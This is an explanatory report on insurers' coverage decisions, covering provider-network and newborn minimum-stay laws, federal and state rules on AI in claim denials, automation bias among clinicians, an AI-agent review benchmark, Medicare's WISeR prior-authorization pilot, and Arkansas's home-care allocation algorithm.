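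Courts are too slow to help someone in a nursing facility. The court ruled against Wickline in 1986, nine years after she lost her leg. Fox died eight months before the jury ruled. In *Lokken*, the court has repeatedly extended deadlines. Elkins moved UnitedHealth's deadline to produce the documents from March 30 to April 29, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Amended Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025) gave the families until September 2026 to ask the court to recognize them as a class. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved that deadline to December 31, 2026, and said the case should be ready for trial by December 6, 2027.

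At the September hearing, Elkins gave the families' experts another month and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest of the schedule. UnitedHealth filed its revised answer three days later, denying nearly all the allegations and arguing that the court should never certify a class. Even if the trial starts on schedule, it will begin more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended.

Five patients were suing in their own names when Tunheim ruled in February 2025. The title page of UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists estates in place of three of them, Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull. In July, Hull's executors had asked to take over his claim in *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026).

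## Any willing provider laws and minimum-stay laws

Appeals and lawsuits begin after an insurer refuses to pay for care. In the 1990s, legislatures also tried to change what insurers did beforehand. Any willing provider laws limited insurers' power to exclude doctors and pharmacies from their networks. Minimum-stay laws set the shortest hospital stay that insurers had to cover after a birth. Economists later found that open networks probably raised spending a little and that longer stays helped only a minority of newborns.

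### Why insurers leave doctors out

Under selective contracting, an insurer signs up only some of the doctors and hospitals in an area and steers its members to them, for example with smaller copayments. Doctors in the network accept lower fees because they expect enough extra patients to make up the difference, as PsychiatryOnline's *Court Hands HMOs Defeat in ‘Any Willing Provider’ Ruling* (2003) explains. *Health Care Costs and Financing*, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that selective contracting led physicians to reduce the fees they negotiated between 1990 and 1992.

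An insurer can also use its contracts to enforce a norm. Suppose Ruth's surgeon regularly keeps patients in the hospital three days longer than the insurer's guidelines allow. The insurer could dispute the extra days for each patient, which takes staff and leads to appeals, or it could let the surgeon's contract lapse. Many contracts let either side end them without giving a reason, so the surgeon might never learn why. If a third of the surgeon's patients belong to the plan, a hint that the contract may not be renewed could be enough to shorten their stays without any denials.

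The insurer would sometimes be right. If the surgeon's patients are no sicker than other surgeons' patients and recover no better, the extra days are probably waste. But a surgeon who takes on frail patients will also have long average stays, and the insurer can't tell the two surgeons apart from the average alone. It is unclear how often insurers dropped doctors for exceeding a norm.

### What any willing provider laws require

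An any willing provider law requires an insurer to admit to its network any provider who accepts the insurer's terms, including its fees. Some states also passed freedom-of-choice laws, which let members use providers outside the network.

Vita (2001), in *Regulatory restrictions on selective contracting*, counted 34 states with any willing provider laws by 1996. In 2003, California Healthline's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Kentucky’s ‘Any-Willing-Provider’ Law* reported that about half the states had such laws, most of which applied only to pharmacies. The counts probably differ because the laws vary widely in scope. Pharmacists rarely have a say in how long a patient stays in the hospital, so a pharmacy law does not help a surgeon who disagrees with a guideline.

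Doctors were divided over any willing provider laws. According to Managed Care's *‘Any Willing Provider’*, some state medical societies kept campaigning for the laws while the American Medical Association turned to other issues, such as whether plans treated physicians fairly. Some doctors who had formed their own networks opposed the laws because being in a selective network gave them an advantage over competitors.

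Even a law that covers every kind of provider has a large gap, because the insurer still writes the terms. Healio's *Supreme Court rules in favor of ‘any willing provider’ state laws* (2012) points out that HMOs could respond with stricter membership qualifications that keep some physicians out. Unless the state restricted such terms, an insurer might, for instance, admit only surgeons who agree in advance to follow its length-of-stay guidelines.

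### *Kentucky Association of Health Plans v. Miller*

Kentucky had one of the broader laws, which covered all providers in a plan's area, and another for chiropractors. Health plans in the state argued that ERISA displaced both. In April 2003 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that it did not.

As in *Rush v. Moran*, the laws survived because they regulated insurance, and the Court used the case to simplify the test for whether a law does so. According to Horty Springer's *Kentucky Ass'n. of Health Plans Inc. v. Miller*, to qualify, a law must be specifically directed at entities engaged in insurance and must substantially affect how the insurer and the insured pool risk. Kentucky's laws met the second condition because they changed the bargains people could make with insurers. Kentuckians could no longer accept a closed network in exchange for a lower premium.

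As with external review, state insurance laws can't regulate plans that pay claims from an employer's own funds, so those plans could keep their networks closed. The laws wouldn't apply to Ruth's Medicare Advantage plan either, because of Medicare's preemption rule.

States have recently tried to apply any willing provider laws to pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers and employers. Bloomberg Government's *State Pharmacy Laws Under Microscope After Appeals Court Rulings* reports that one federal appeals court overturned parts of Oklahoma's law in 2023 and another has since ruled against Tennessee's. *Miller* still protects laws aimed at insurers, but states have had trouble extending them beyond insurers.

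### What open networks cost

Supporters of any willing provider laws expected more competition among providers to lower spending. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, has argued that the laws are more likely to raise it. A pharmacy that offers an insurer a 15% discount expects to gain customers from pharmacies outside the network. If every competitor can join at the same price, the discount brings in few new customers, and the pharmacy has much less reason to offer it.

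The evidence mostly supports the FTC. In *The Effect of Any Willing Provider and Freedom of Choice Laws on Prescription Drug Expenditures*, Klick and Wright (2015) examined state laws passed between 1991 and 2009. Any willing provider laws raised spending on prescription drugs by about 5% beyond existing trends, while freedom-of-choice laws had no significant effect.

Vita looked at health spending more broadly, partly because selective contracting can save an insurer money without reducing total spending. If managed care plans attract healthier patients, sicker ones stay in fee-for-service insurance and costs rise there. Even so, states with highly restrictive laws spent about 2% more on health care than states without them.

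Vita was an economist at the FTC, and Joshua Wright was one of its commissioners when the drug study appeared, so the research isn't independent of the agency. There is no obvious reason to think the results are wrong, and they fit the bargaining argument. But higher spending isn't always a loss to patients. Spending would rise if doctors charged more, but it would also rise if they felt freer to order care that patients needed.

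No study appears to have tested whether any willing provider laws reduced denials or improved patients' health. The claim that they protect patients from rigid norms is plausible for the few laws that cover doctors, but it is based only on reasoning about incentives.

### From one night to two

Legislators who passed minimum-stay laws replaced the insurer's number of hospital days with their own and left the networks alone. *The impact of early discharge laws on the health of newborns* (Evans, Garthwaite and Wei, 2008) reports that the average hospital stay fell from 3.9 days in 1970 to 2.1 in 1992 after a vaginal birth, and from 7.8 days to 4.0 after a cesarean. Insurers were only partly responsible, because some hospitals were short of beds and some doctors and mothers wanted to make childbirth less medical.

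Stays kept getting shorter, and by 1995 nearly half of vaginal births involved a single day in the hospital, in line with Milliman's goal. Newspapers wrote about "drive-through deliveries" and about babies who went home early and developed serious illnesses that might have been caught during a longer stay.

Maryland passed the first minimum-stay law in 1995, and more than forty states had one within about three years. Self-funded employer plans were again exempt, so state legislators asked Congress to close the gap. The Senate voted 98 to 0 for the Newborns' and Mothers' Health Protection Act, and President Clinton signed it in September 1996. From January 1998, health plans had to cover at least 48 hours in the hospital after a vaginal birth and 96 hours after a cesarean. A doctor could discharge a mother sooner after consulting her.

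Medical societies had recommended the same 48 and 96 hours, but there was little evidence for those numbers. Almond and Doyle's *After Midnight* quotes a 2001 report to Congress, which said that current knowledge did not provide "conclusive evidence" about the ideal stay. Critics had complained that too little research supported Milliman's goals, and legislators had now written numbers with the same weakness into law.

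The laws changed practice. Before California's law took effect in August 1997, 82% of privately insured babies from uncomplicated vaginal births went home within about a day. Six months after it took effect, 50% did. Many mothers still chose to leave early, or their doctors sent them home. *Newborn early discharge revisited* (2003), a survey of California mothers with low-risk births, found that about 49% of the babies went home early in 1999.

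### Whether the extra night helped

Doctors keep sicker babies in the hospital longer, so simply comparing babies who stayed longer with babies who left early would be misleading. Researchers therefore looked for events that changed the length of stay but were unrelated to the babies' health.

Madden, Soumerai and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of a law against early postpartum discharge on newborn follow-up*, studied 20,366 mothers and babies at a Massachusetts HMO after normal vaginal births. In 1994 the HMO introduced a program of one night in the hospital plus a nurse's visit at home, and in 1996 the state required longer coverage. They tracked outcomes over time to see whether these changed abruptly when either policy began.

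HealthDay's *Discharging Babies Early Not Necessarily Harmful* reports that stays of under two nights rose from 29% to about 66% of births under the HMO's program, then fell sharply after the state law. Neither change clearly affected the rates of emergency visits or readmissions, which Newswise (2002) gives as about 1.1% and 1.5%. A companion study, *Effects on breastfeeding of changes in maternity length-of-stay policy*, also found no effect on whether mothers started or continued breastfeeding.

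The Massachusetts law brought back the second night, but it also reduced the number of babies who had a checkup on their third or fourth day, when problems are most likely to appear. The share who had one had risen to roughly 64% under the HMO's program, which partly replaced the second night with these checkups, and it fell to 53% after the law. The checkups may have been worth more than the extra night. Evans and colleagues cite research on Ohio's Medicaid program in which babies seen within three days of discharge were less likely to return to the hospital.

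The Massachusetts study could easily have missed a modest benefit, since 1.5% of 20,366 babies is only about 300 readmissions. California has far more births. In 2006, Ashlesha Datar and Neeraj Sood used its public records from 1995 to 2000 and estimated that the federal law cut the odds of readmission within 28 days by 9.3% in its first year and by nearly 20% in its third.

Most of this effect was probably an artifact of the data. The public records gave only the year of birth, but Evans and colleagues obtained a restricted version with exact dates. These showed a spike in readmissions in December 1997, during a severe flu season and just before the federal law took effect. In the yearly data, the spike exaggerated the law's apparent benefit by making the period before it look unusually bad. After reproducing results close to Datar and Sood's, Evans and colleagues tracked trends by month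 and left out the last four months of 1997. The overall reduction in the odds of readmission shrank to about 2%, which was not statistically significant.

Almond and Doyle compared babies born just before midnight with babies born just after, a comparison that didn't depend on when a law took effect. Hospitals bill by the number of midnights a patient stays, so a baby born at 11:55 p.m. uses up a covered night within five minutes, while one born at 12:05 a.m. has almost a full day before the count begins. The two babies are otherwise very similar, since it is hard to time a vaginal birth to the minute.

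Almond and Doyle compared nearly 100,000 California births within about 20 minutes of midnight. Babies born just after midnight stayed in the hospital an average of a quarter of a night longer than those born just before. Most of the extra time came from babies staying two nights instead of one before California's 1997 minimum-stay law, and three instead of two afterward. The study found no effect on readmissions or deaths in either period.

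They describe these estimates as precise, which is true for the whole group. Their main results rule out a reduction of more than about 5% in deaths within 28 days for babies born after midnight. But only about one in four of these babies stayed an extra night because they were born after midnight. If those who stayed received the entire benefit, the reduction among them could be around four times as large, so the study can't exclude a worthwhile benefit for them.

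### Which newborns gained

Evans and colleagues also looked separately at riskier births, which many other researchers had left out. The table shows their results for about 2.6 million births in California, as percentage-point changes adjusted for existing trends and for differences among the mothers and hospitals. The figures for Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, combine the effects of the federal law and California's later extension of its own law to all Medicaid births.

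| Type of birth | Insurance | Sent home early before the laws | Change in early discharge | Readmitted within 28 days before the laws | Change in readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaginal, no complications | Private | 86% | −30 | 3.2% | +0.1 |
| | Medicaid | 75% | −18 | 3.9% | −0.3 |
| Vaginal, with complications | Private | 71% | −27 | 3.6% | −0.1 |
| | Medicaid | 58% | −20 | 4.4% | −0.7 |
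| Cesarean | Private | 85% | −13 | 2.3% | −0.3 |
| | Medicaid | 81% | −7 | 3.3% | −0.1 |

The largest group, privately insured babies from uncomplicated vaginal births, had the biggest change in early discharge but no detectable benefit. Readmissions fell significantly after privately insured cesareans. They also fell for both groups of Medicaid vaginal births once California extended its law.

The law lengthened the stay of only about 13 in every 100 babies, so the 0.3-point drop in readmissions after cesareans works out to more than two points among those babies, against a starting rate of about 2.3%. For a baby who would otherwise have gone home early, the longer stay may have removed most of the risk of readmission.

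These results are less certain than the finding of no benefit for routine births. When Evans and colleagues allowed for more complicated trends over time, the significant reductions disappeared, though the researchers thought the added trend terms might be fitting noise. Readmission is also an imperfect measure of health. Jaundice was the most common reason for readmission, and a hospital that treats jaundice during a longer first stay avoids a readmission even if the baby ends up no healthier.

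In *Estimating Heterogeneity in the Benefits of Medical Treatment Intensity*, Evans and Garthwaite used records from before the laws to estimate each baby's chance of going home early, based on details such as birth weight, complications and the mother's age. They then divided later births into thirds by that chance. The babies least likely to leave early gained the most from the laws, and the vast majority gained nothing.

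That explains much of the disagreement. Madden and colleagues studied only normal deliveries. In Almond and Doyle's study, the babies who stayed longer because of a billing rule were mostly at low risk, since seriously ill babies would have stayed anyway. It doesn't explain everything, because Almond and Doyle also found no consistent benefit in riskier groups, though those groups included fewer births.

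Almond and Doyle concluded that doctors can identify the newborns who need more time in the hospital. That may well be true, but before the laws, doctors didn't always keep these babies there. According to Evans and Garthwaite, 41% of California babies weighing less than 2,500 grams (about five and a half pounds) went home early in 1995 and 1996, compared with 27% after the federal law.

The laws were an expensive way to reach these babies. Evans and colleagues estimated that they cost $414 million in California in 2000 and prevented 912 readmissions, or about $450,000 each. Almond and Doyle estimated that the yearly cost was about half as much. Mothers may also have valued the rest, but Evans and colleagues calculated that for the laws to pay off, each mother would have had to value the extra night at nearly $6,500, about three times what it cost.

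Evans and colleagues suggest guaranteeing the longer stay only for complicated births. Hospitals might then label more births as complicated, so the rule would work best with conditions that are easy to verify, such as low birth weight.

### A doctor's freedom or a guaranteed minimum

Any willing provider laws weaken an insurer's norm by making it harder to drop a surgeon who asks for more days. The surgeon can ask on behalf of any patient, including one with a problem that legislators didn't foresee. But the insurer can still refuse to pay for those days, and the surgeon may have accepted its guidelines in order to join its network. Minimum-stay laws weaken the norm by requiring the insurer to pay without deciding whether the patient needs the time. They help even a patient whose doctor never argues.

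Like the cap it replaced, the minimum applies one number to people with different needs. Its mistakes are usually less dangerous, because a mother who feels well can leave early, while a patient whose coverage ends too soon may have no way to stay. But a law that guarantees two nights after a vaginal birth doesn't protect a baby who needs a third.

A minimum for nursing care would have similar problems. If a law required insurers to cover at least 20 days for the invented group of hip patients from earlier, who need 16.6 days on average, about 27% would still need longer. If the insurer stopped paying on day 20, the group would lose an average of 2.7 days of needed care per patient, compared with 3.8 under a cap at 16.6. If nursing homes also kept everyone until day 20 because payment was guaranteed, the insurer would pay for an average of 6.1 unnecessary days per patient.

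## Rules on AI and human review in coverage decisions

In the 1990s, legislators told insurers which providers to admit to their networks and how many nights in hospital to cover. Since 2023, federal and state officials have instead regulated how insurers use software in coverage decisions. Most of the new rules allow software to help but require a clinician to make the decision to deny coverage. They rely on the clinician to notice when the software is wrong, and experiments suggest that doctors often don't.

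### Medicare's rule for private plans

CMS issued the main federal rule in April 2023, and it took effect in January 2024. The rule requires Medicare Advantage plans to apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. A plan can write its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence. When deciding whether care is medically necessary, the plan must consider the member's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

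In February 2024, CMS sent plans a memo explaining how its coverage rule applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but it can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must reassess the patient before sending a termination notice and can stop paying only if she no longer meets Medicare's criteria. A plan breaks the rule if its software bases coverage decisions on a large data set instead of the patient's own records.

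Under this guidance, a 17-day forecast can prompt a review of Ruth's case on day 15, but it can't alone determine the outcome. The word "alone" is the weak point. A reviewer who has seen the forecast can end coverage on the predicted day and cite a therapy note that says she walked the length of a corridor. An auditor reading the file would have trouble telling whether the note or the forecast led to the decision.

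The rule doesn't seem to have changed admissions much. In June 2024, five months after the rule took effect, UnitedHealthcare was refusing requests for nursing-facility care at about the same rate as in 2022. Decisions to end a stay may have improved more, but nobody has published comparable figures for them.

CMS can audit and fine plans, though it doesn't appear to have announced a penalty for ending care based on a forecast. In late 2024 it proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system was involved. It left that requirement out of the final rule in April 2025 and said it would keep considering the subject. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that federal rules set some standards for AI in these plans but don't require a plan to have any process for meeting them.

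CMS also requires insurers to decide faster. Undark (2026) reports that new prior authorization deadlines took effect in January 2026 for most publicly funded plans, which generally have seven days to answer a routine request and 72 hours for an urgent one. Faster answers help patients, but the deadlines also give insurers another reason to automate.

### What the states forbid

In 2024, California passed SB 1120, the first prominent state law on AI in coverage decisions. Several states followed in 2025, and legislators elsewhere introduced similar bills in 2026.

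| State law | In force | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, or rely solely on group data. A physician or another qualified professional must decide. |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly." Insurers may still use one for administrative support and fraud detection. |
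| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or change care. Insurers must review its performance at least every quarter. |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial on grounds of medical necessity, and insurers must disclose that they use it. |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each such denial individually, using independent judgment, and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. |

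Nebraska's law is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer only has to show that something besides the software supported the denial. Texas's law looks much stricter, but it is unclear what "partly" covers. If a doctor denies coverage because of a summary the software wrote, the software has arguably made part of the decision. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, according to Mello and colleagues. The patient's own doctor may therefore never find out that software was involved.

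Arizona's wording has the advantage of not depending on what counts as AI. It applies both to a medical director who signs whatever a nurse recommends and to one who signs whatever a simple list like Cigna's PxDx produces. But none of these laws sets a minimum time for a doctor's review, so an insurer can technically comply with a very quick one.

Like other state insurance laws, these don't apply to Ruth's Medicare Advantage plan or to self-funded employer plans, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. They mainly protect people who buy their own insurance or whose employer buys it from an insurer.

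The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws in general. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for legislation to override them. The argument for these limits is that a company operating nationally shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of AI rules.

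KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* notes that the administration is seeking to override state rules while testing AI in Medicare. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and overriding one takes a court or Congress. States also have an unusually strong claim to regulate insurance, because a 1945 federal law leaves most insurance regulation to them. The state laws have support in both parties, and Texas's is among the strictest.

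### The case for automatic approval

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states in 2024 and found that 84% used AI for some operational purpose. Mello and colleagues report that 56% used it in utilization management, 44% in claims processing and 37% in prior authorization. The figures are two years old, so current use is probably higher.

Automatic approval is the easiest of these uses to defend. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, so most patients who wait for a decision are approved. If software can recognize the obvious cases, those patients get their care sooner and nobody has to read their charts.

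In June 2025, insurers pledged to require prior authorization for fewer services by 2026. By 2027, they would standardize electronic requests and give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time, provided the doctor had sent all the documents. They could hardly approve requests that quickly without software. The pledge is voluntary, so an insurer that misses these goals risks bad publicity but no fine.

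Some companies sell systems that can't refuse a request. Anterior's software, for example, recommends either approving a request or sending it to a person. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compares the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. Error rates were similar for most groups of patients, within a margin of five percentage points, but there were too few cases to draw a conclusion about race. This is a vendor's study of its own product, and it treats the nurses' decisions as correct, so, like CVS's test in 2019, it would miss any mistake that the software and the staff both made.

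Software that can approve requests but not refuse them can still affect refusals. Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 requests and its nurses spend ten minutes on each. Software then approves 700 immediately. The insurer could keep the same staff and spend 33 minutes on each of the remaining 300, which would probably improve its decisions. It could also cut the staff by 70% and still spend ten minutes on each. Or it could start reviewing services that weren't worth checking before, so more patients would need approval.

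KFF Health News reports that executives from nearly every major insurer told Wall Street analysts this year that using AI for coverage decisions would help them save money. The savings might come from less paperwork, from refusing more care, or from both. CVS's estimates from 2022 suggest that refusing care saves more, since refusing inpatient requests had saved nearly 200 times as much as approving them automatically could save in staff time.

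### Whether doctors catch the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in a 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

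In another 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, about 76% with an ordinary AI model, and about 62% with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing them an explanation of the biased model's reasoning didn't undo the drop in accuracy.

Training doesn't seem to be enough either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Those who received sound advice from a language model scored 85% on a set of diagnostic cases, while those whose advice contained errors in half of the cases scored 73%.

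All three experiments tested diagnosis, and no published experiment appears to have tested insurers' reviewers in the same way. Reviewers might do better, because comparing a chart with written criteria is easier than judging a shadow on a mammogram. But they might do worse, because they often work quickly, never see the patient, and may have a manager who prefers one answer, as naviHealth's case managers did. The results are a poor basis for assuming that a doctor's review will catch most errors.

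Software can also influence a reviewer without recommending anything. Mello and colleagues worry that when an AI tool gathers and summarizes the evidence, the summary may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. Suppose a summary of Ruth's records includes her 150-foot walk with a walker but omits her fall on day 13. A careful, independent physician could read it and wrongly end her coverage, and under most of the state laws the decision would still count as the physician's.

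Mello and colleagues base their concerns on earlier research, public reports and their own assessments of tools at Stanford's hospitals, so they can't say how often reviewers are misled. They found that some hospital staff who prepare coverage requests have a very limited understanding of how generative AI works. They suspect the same of insurers' claims staff, who often lack clinical training and work under extreme time pressure. If staff accept wrong outputs, a tool that learns from what they accept could get worse.

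It can be hard to tell whether a tool is biasing reviewers or helping them review better. When denials rose in UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test of a machine-assisted tool, the company attributed the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The company may be right. If the tool found a note showing that a patient didn't meet the criteria, denying coverage was the more accurate decision. But denials would also rise if reviewers deferred to the tool.

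The company could have checked by asking independent doctors to judge the disputed cases from the full chart, without seeing the tool's output. It could also have counted how often the tool found overlooked evidence in the patient's favor. Hurried reviewers presumably miss evidence both for and against the patient, so a tool that mostly found reasons to refuse would be suspicious.

A required signature still has some value because it makes a licensed professional responsible for the refusal and gives the patient's doctor someone to argue with. But an insurer can provide a signature with very little effort, while actually reviewing the chart again takes time that the software was supposed to save.

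### How well AI agents do the reviewing

If human reviewers are an unreliable check, the software's accuracy matters more. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 75 simulated tasks, 25 of them insurers' reviews. An agent had to take in a request, find the relevant policy in a handbook of 1,290 documents, pass the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision. The best agent completed 28.0% of all tasks, and the best score on the insurer reviews alone was 41.3%.

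A task counted as complete only if the agent passed every check, including the paperwork, so the agents' failing six tasks in ten doesn't mean they reached the wrong coverage decision that often. The researchers had no full set of human scores for comparison. AI companies have since released stronger models, so current agents would probably do better.

The agent that did best on insurer reviews mostly failed the same tasks each time, and this pattern may be more useful to know than the scores. It tried each of the 25 tasks three times and completed ten every time, one once, and 14 never. An insurer that ran this agent twice and compared the answers would therefore catch few of its mistakes.

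Across all the agents, invented facts accounted for less than 1% of failures. Errors of medical or procedural judgment caused 35%, and in the most common type, the agent found the right evidence but applied the criteria to it wrongly. This is hard for a busy physician to spot because the facts in the write-up are true.

Chen and colleagues also had one agent request approval on behalf of a doctor while another reviewed the request for the insurer. Together, the agents completed none of the 23 cases to the required standard, although the first agent had completed 30% of them alone. Most of the cases never reached the point where the physician's decision was complete. Doctors and insurers are both buying AI tools, so exchanges of this kind are likely to become common.

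### How Medicare pays WISeR's reviewers

In 2023, services that needed prior authorization made up less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. The WISeR test, which began in January 2026, extended prior authorization to 41 more types of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. CMS assigned a private company to each state and encouraged it to use AI.

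The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request, and nothing when they approve one. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the agency starts with the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in the same region has the service, then deducts an allowance for savings that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have made anyway. The company gets a percentage of the rest, adjusted for its accuracy and speed. If the average were $1,000, the allowance 10% and the company's share 15% (all invented figures), a refusal would earn $135.

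CMS has tried to offset this incentive. Its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review every refusal, and CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if urgent. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. The company bears the cost of each new review and loses its payment if it later approves the request or the patient wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can cut the pay of companies that are slow or inaccurate.

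Losing the payment deters only refusals that somebody challenges. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests, and doctors resubmit 40 and win them all. The company earns nothing from those 40 but keeps its payment for the other 60, unless an audit finds them. Audits are therefore the more important safeguard, provided CMS samples refusals nobody has disputed. The guide also lets companies refuse requests over technical errors, and its conditions for payment don't clearly rule out paying for those refusals.

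Patients can't appeal such a refusal directly. The doctor has to provide the treatment anyway, bill Medicare and appeal once the claim is denied. Few doctors will want to implant an expensive nerve stimulator on those terms. A doctor may also skip prior authorization, but Medicare then holds the payment until the company has reviewed the records.

The best feature of the design may be its exemptions. A provider who submits at least ten requests and gets 90% of them approved is exempt from seeking approval for at least a year. This spares reliable doctors the paperwork and saves the companies money on reviews that earn them little.

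### WISeR's first months

The launch went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the program and has published them in batches. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters from CMS confronting four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Innovaccer's online portal in Ohio was due to open on January 5 but still wasn't working on February 5, after a one-month extension from CMS.

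Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said these problems hadn't affected its clinical reviews. More worryingly, CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance.

It is harder to tell how much patients suffered. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the Foundation says the records reveal widespread delays and reports of harm. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) highlights 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. A count of denials can't show how many were wrong, and many of the complaints come from providers who lose income when Medicare refuses to pay. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used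 to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

The first study of the program's effects appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026 to compare the six states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out didn't change significantly, which suggests that prior authorization caused the drop.

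Much of the effect on injections came from preventing growth. In the raw figures from *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), injections fell 7% in the six states while they rose 14% elsewhere.

The drop in injections also shrank quickly, from about 21% in the first three months to about 9% in the next three. The drop in the other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. Some of the early drop was probably delay, since patients whose requests were stuck in a backlog in February could still have had their injections in May. Doctors may also have learned what to write in their requests. In Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett said the extra work might in the end produce "relatively little change in who gets care."

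Neprash says the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also can't isolate the effect of AI, because the six states got prior authorization, AI and a new way of paying reviewers at once. If CMS paid some of the companies a flat fee per review and the rest a share of savings, it could at least find out how much the payment method matters.

Congress may end WISeR before anyone learns more. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, ruled in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the program to lawmakers before starting it. The ruling allowed a repeal vote, which failed in the Senate in July by 46 to 50 along party lines. A House committee had already approved a bill to cut off the program's funding, but the bill stalled. The stopgap law that funds the government,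 including WISeR, expires on December 11.

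## Algorithms that allocate home-care hours and donor organs

Several state AI laws let software approve care but leave refusals to a person. That works only if approving care for one patient doesn't mean refusing it to another, which is roughly true when the scarce resource is money but not when it is donor organs. The lessons of managed care may therefore apply to some kinds of rationing better than others. Arkansas and Idaho have used formulas to limit home care for disabled people, and the UK uses one to decide who gets a donated liver.

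### Tiers of hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays attendants to help people with severe physical disabilities wash, dress, eat and get out of bed. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used discretion to set the weekly hours. The state then adopted a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which Colin Lecher described in *The Verge* in 2018. An assessor enters the answers to a long questionnaire, and software uses about 60 of them to put the person in a tier with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved.

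In a 2016 order, federal judge Marshall named two more people whose care the state had reduced: Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease. Ledgerwood and others also sued in state court, saying the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43% (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017, Justia). People with small cuts or none had little reason to sue, so the average cut across the program was probably lower.

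Arkansas had a fair argument for the change, because nurses differ and two people with the same disability could get very different hours. Researchers led by Brant Fries of the University of Michigan had developed the groups from records of the care that home-care clients received. Arkansas turned this research norm into a quota by attaching fixed hours to each group.

Suppose 100 people fall into one tier. Half of them used to get 20 hours a week and half got 40, and the state now gives everyone the average of 30. Total spending stays the same, but 50 people lose a quarter of their care. The new hours are fairer if the old difference arose because some nurses were more generous than others, but dangerous if the 40-hour group included people who can't turn over in bed without help. The software can't distinguish these cases unless the questionnaire records the difference, and the nurse who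 can see it no longer sets the hours.

Mistakes in the software also came out during the litigation. Lecher reported that the company that installed it used a version that didn't account for diabetes and also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly lowering their hours. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who brought the cases, kept a list of absurd results. In one, an assessor recorded that someone had no foot problems because they were an amputee.

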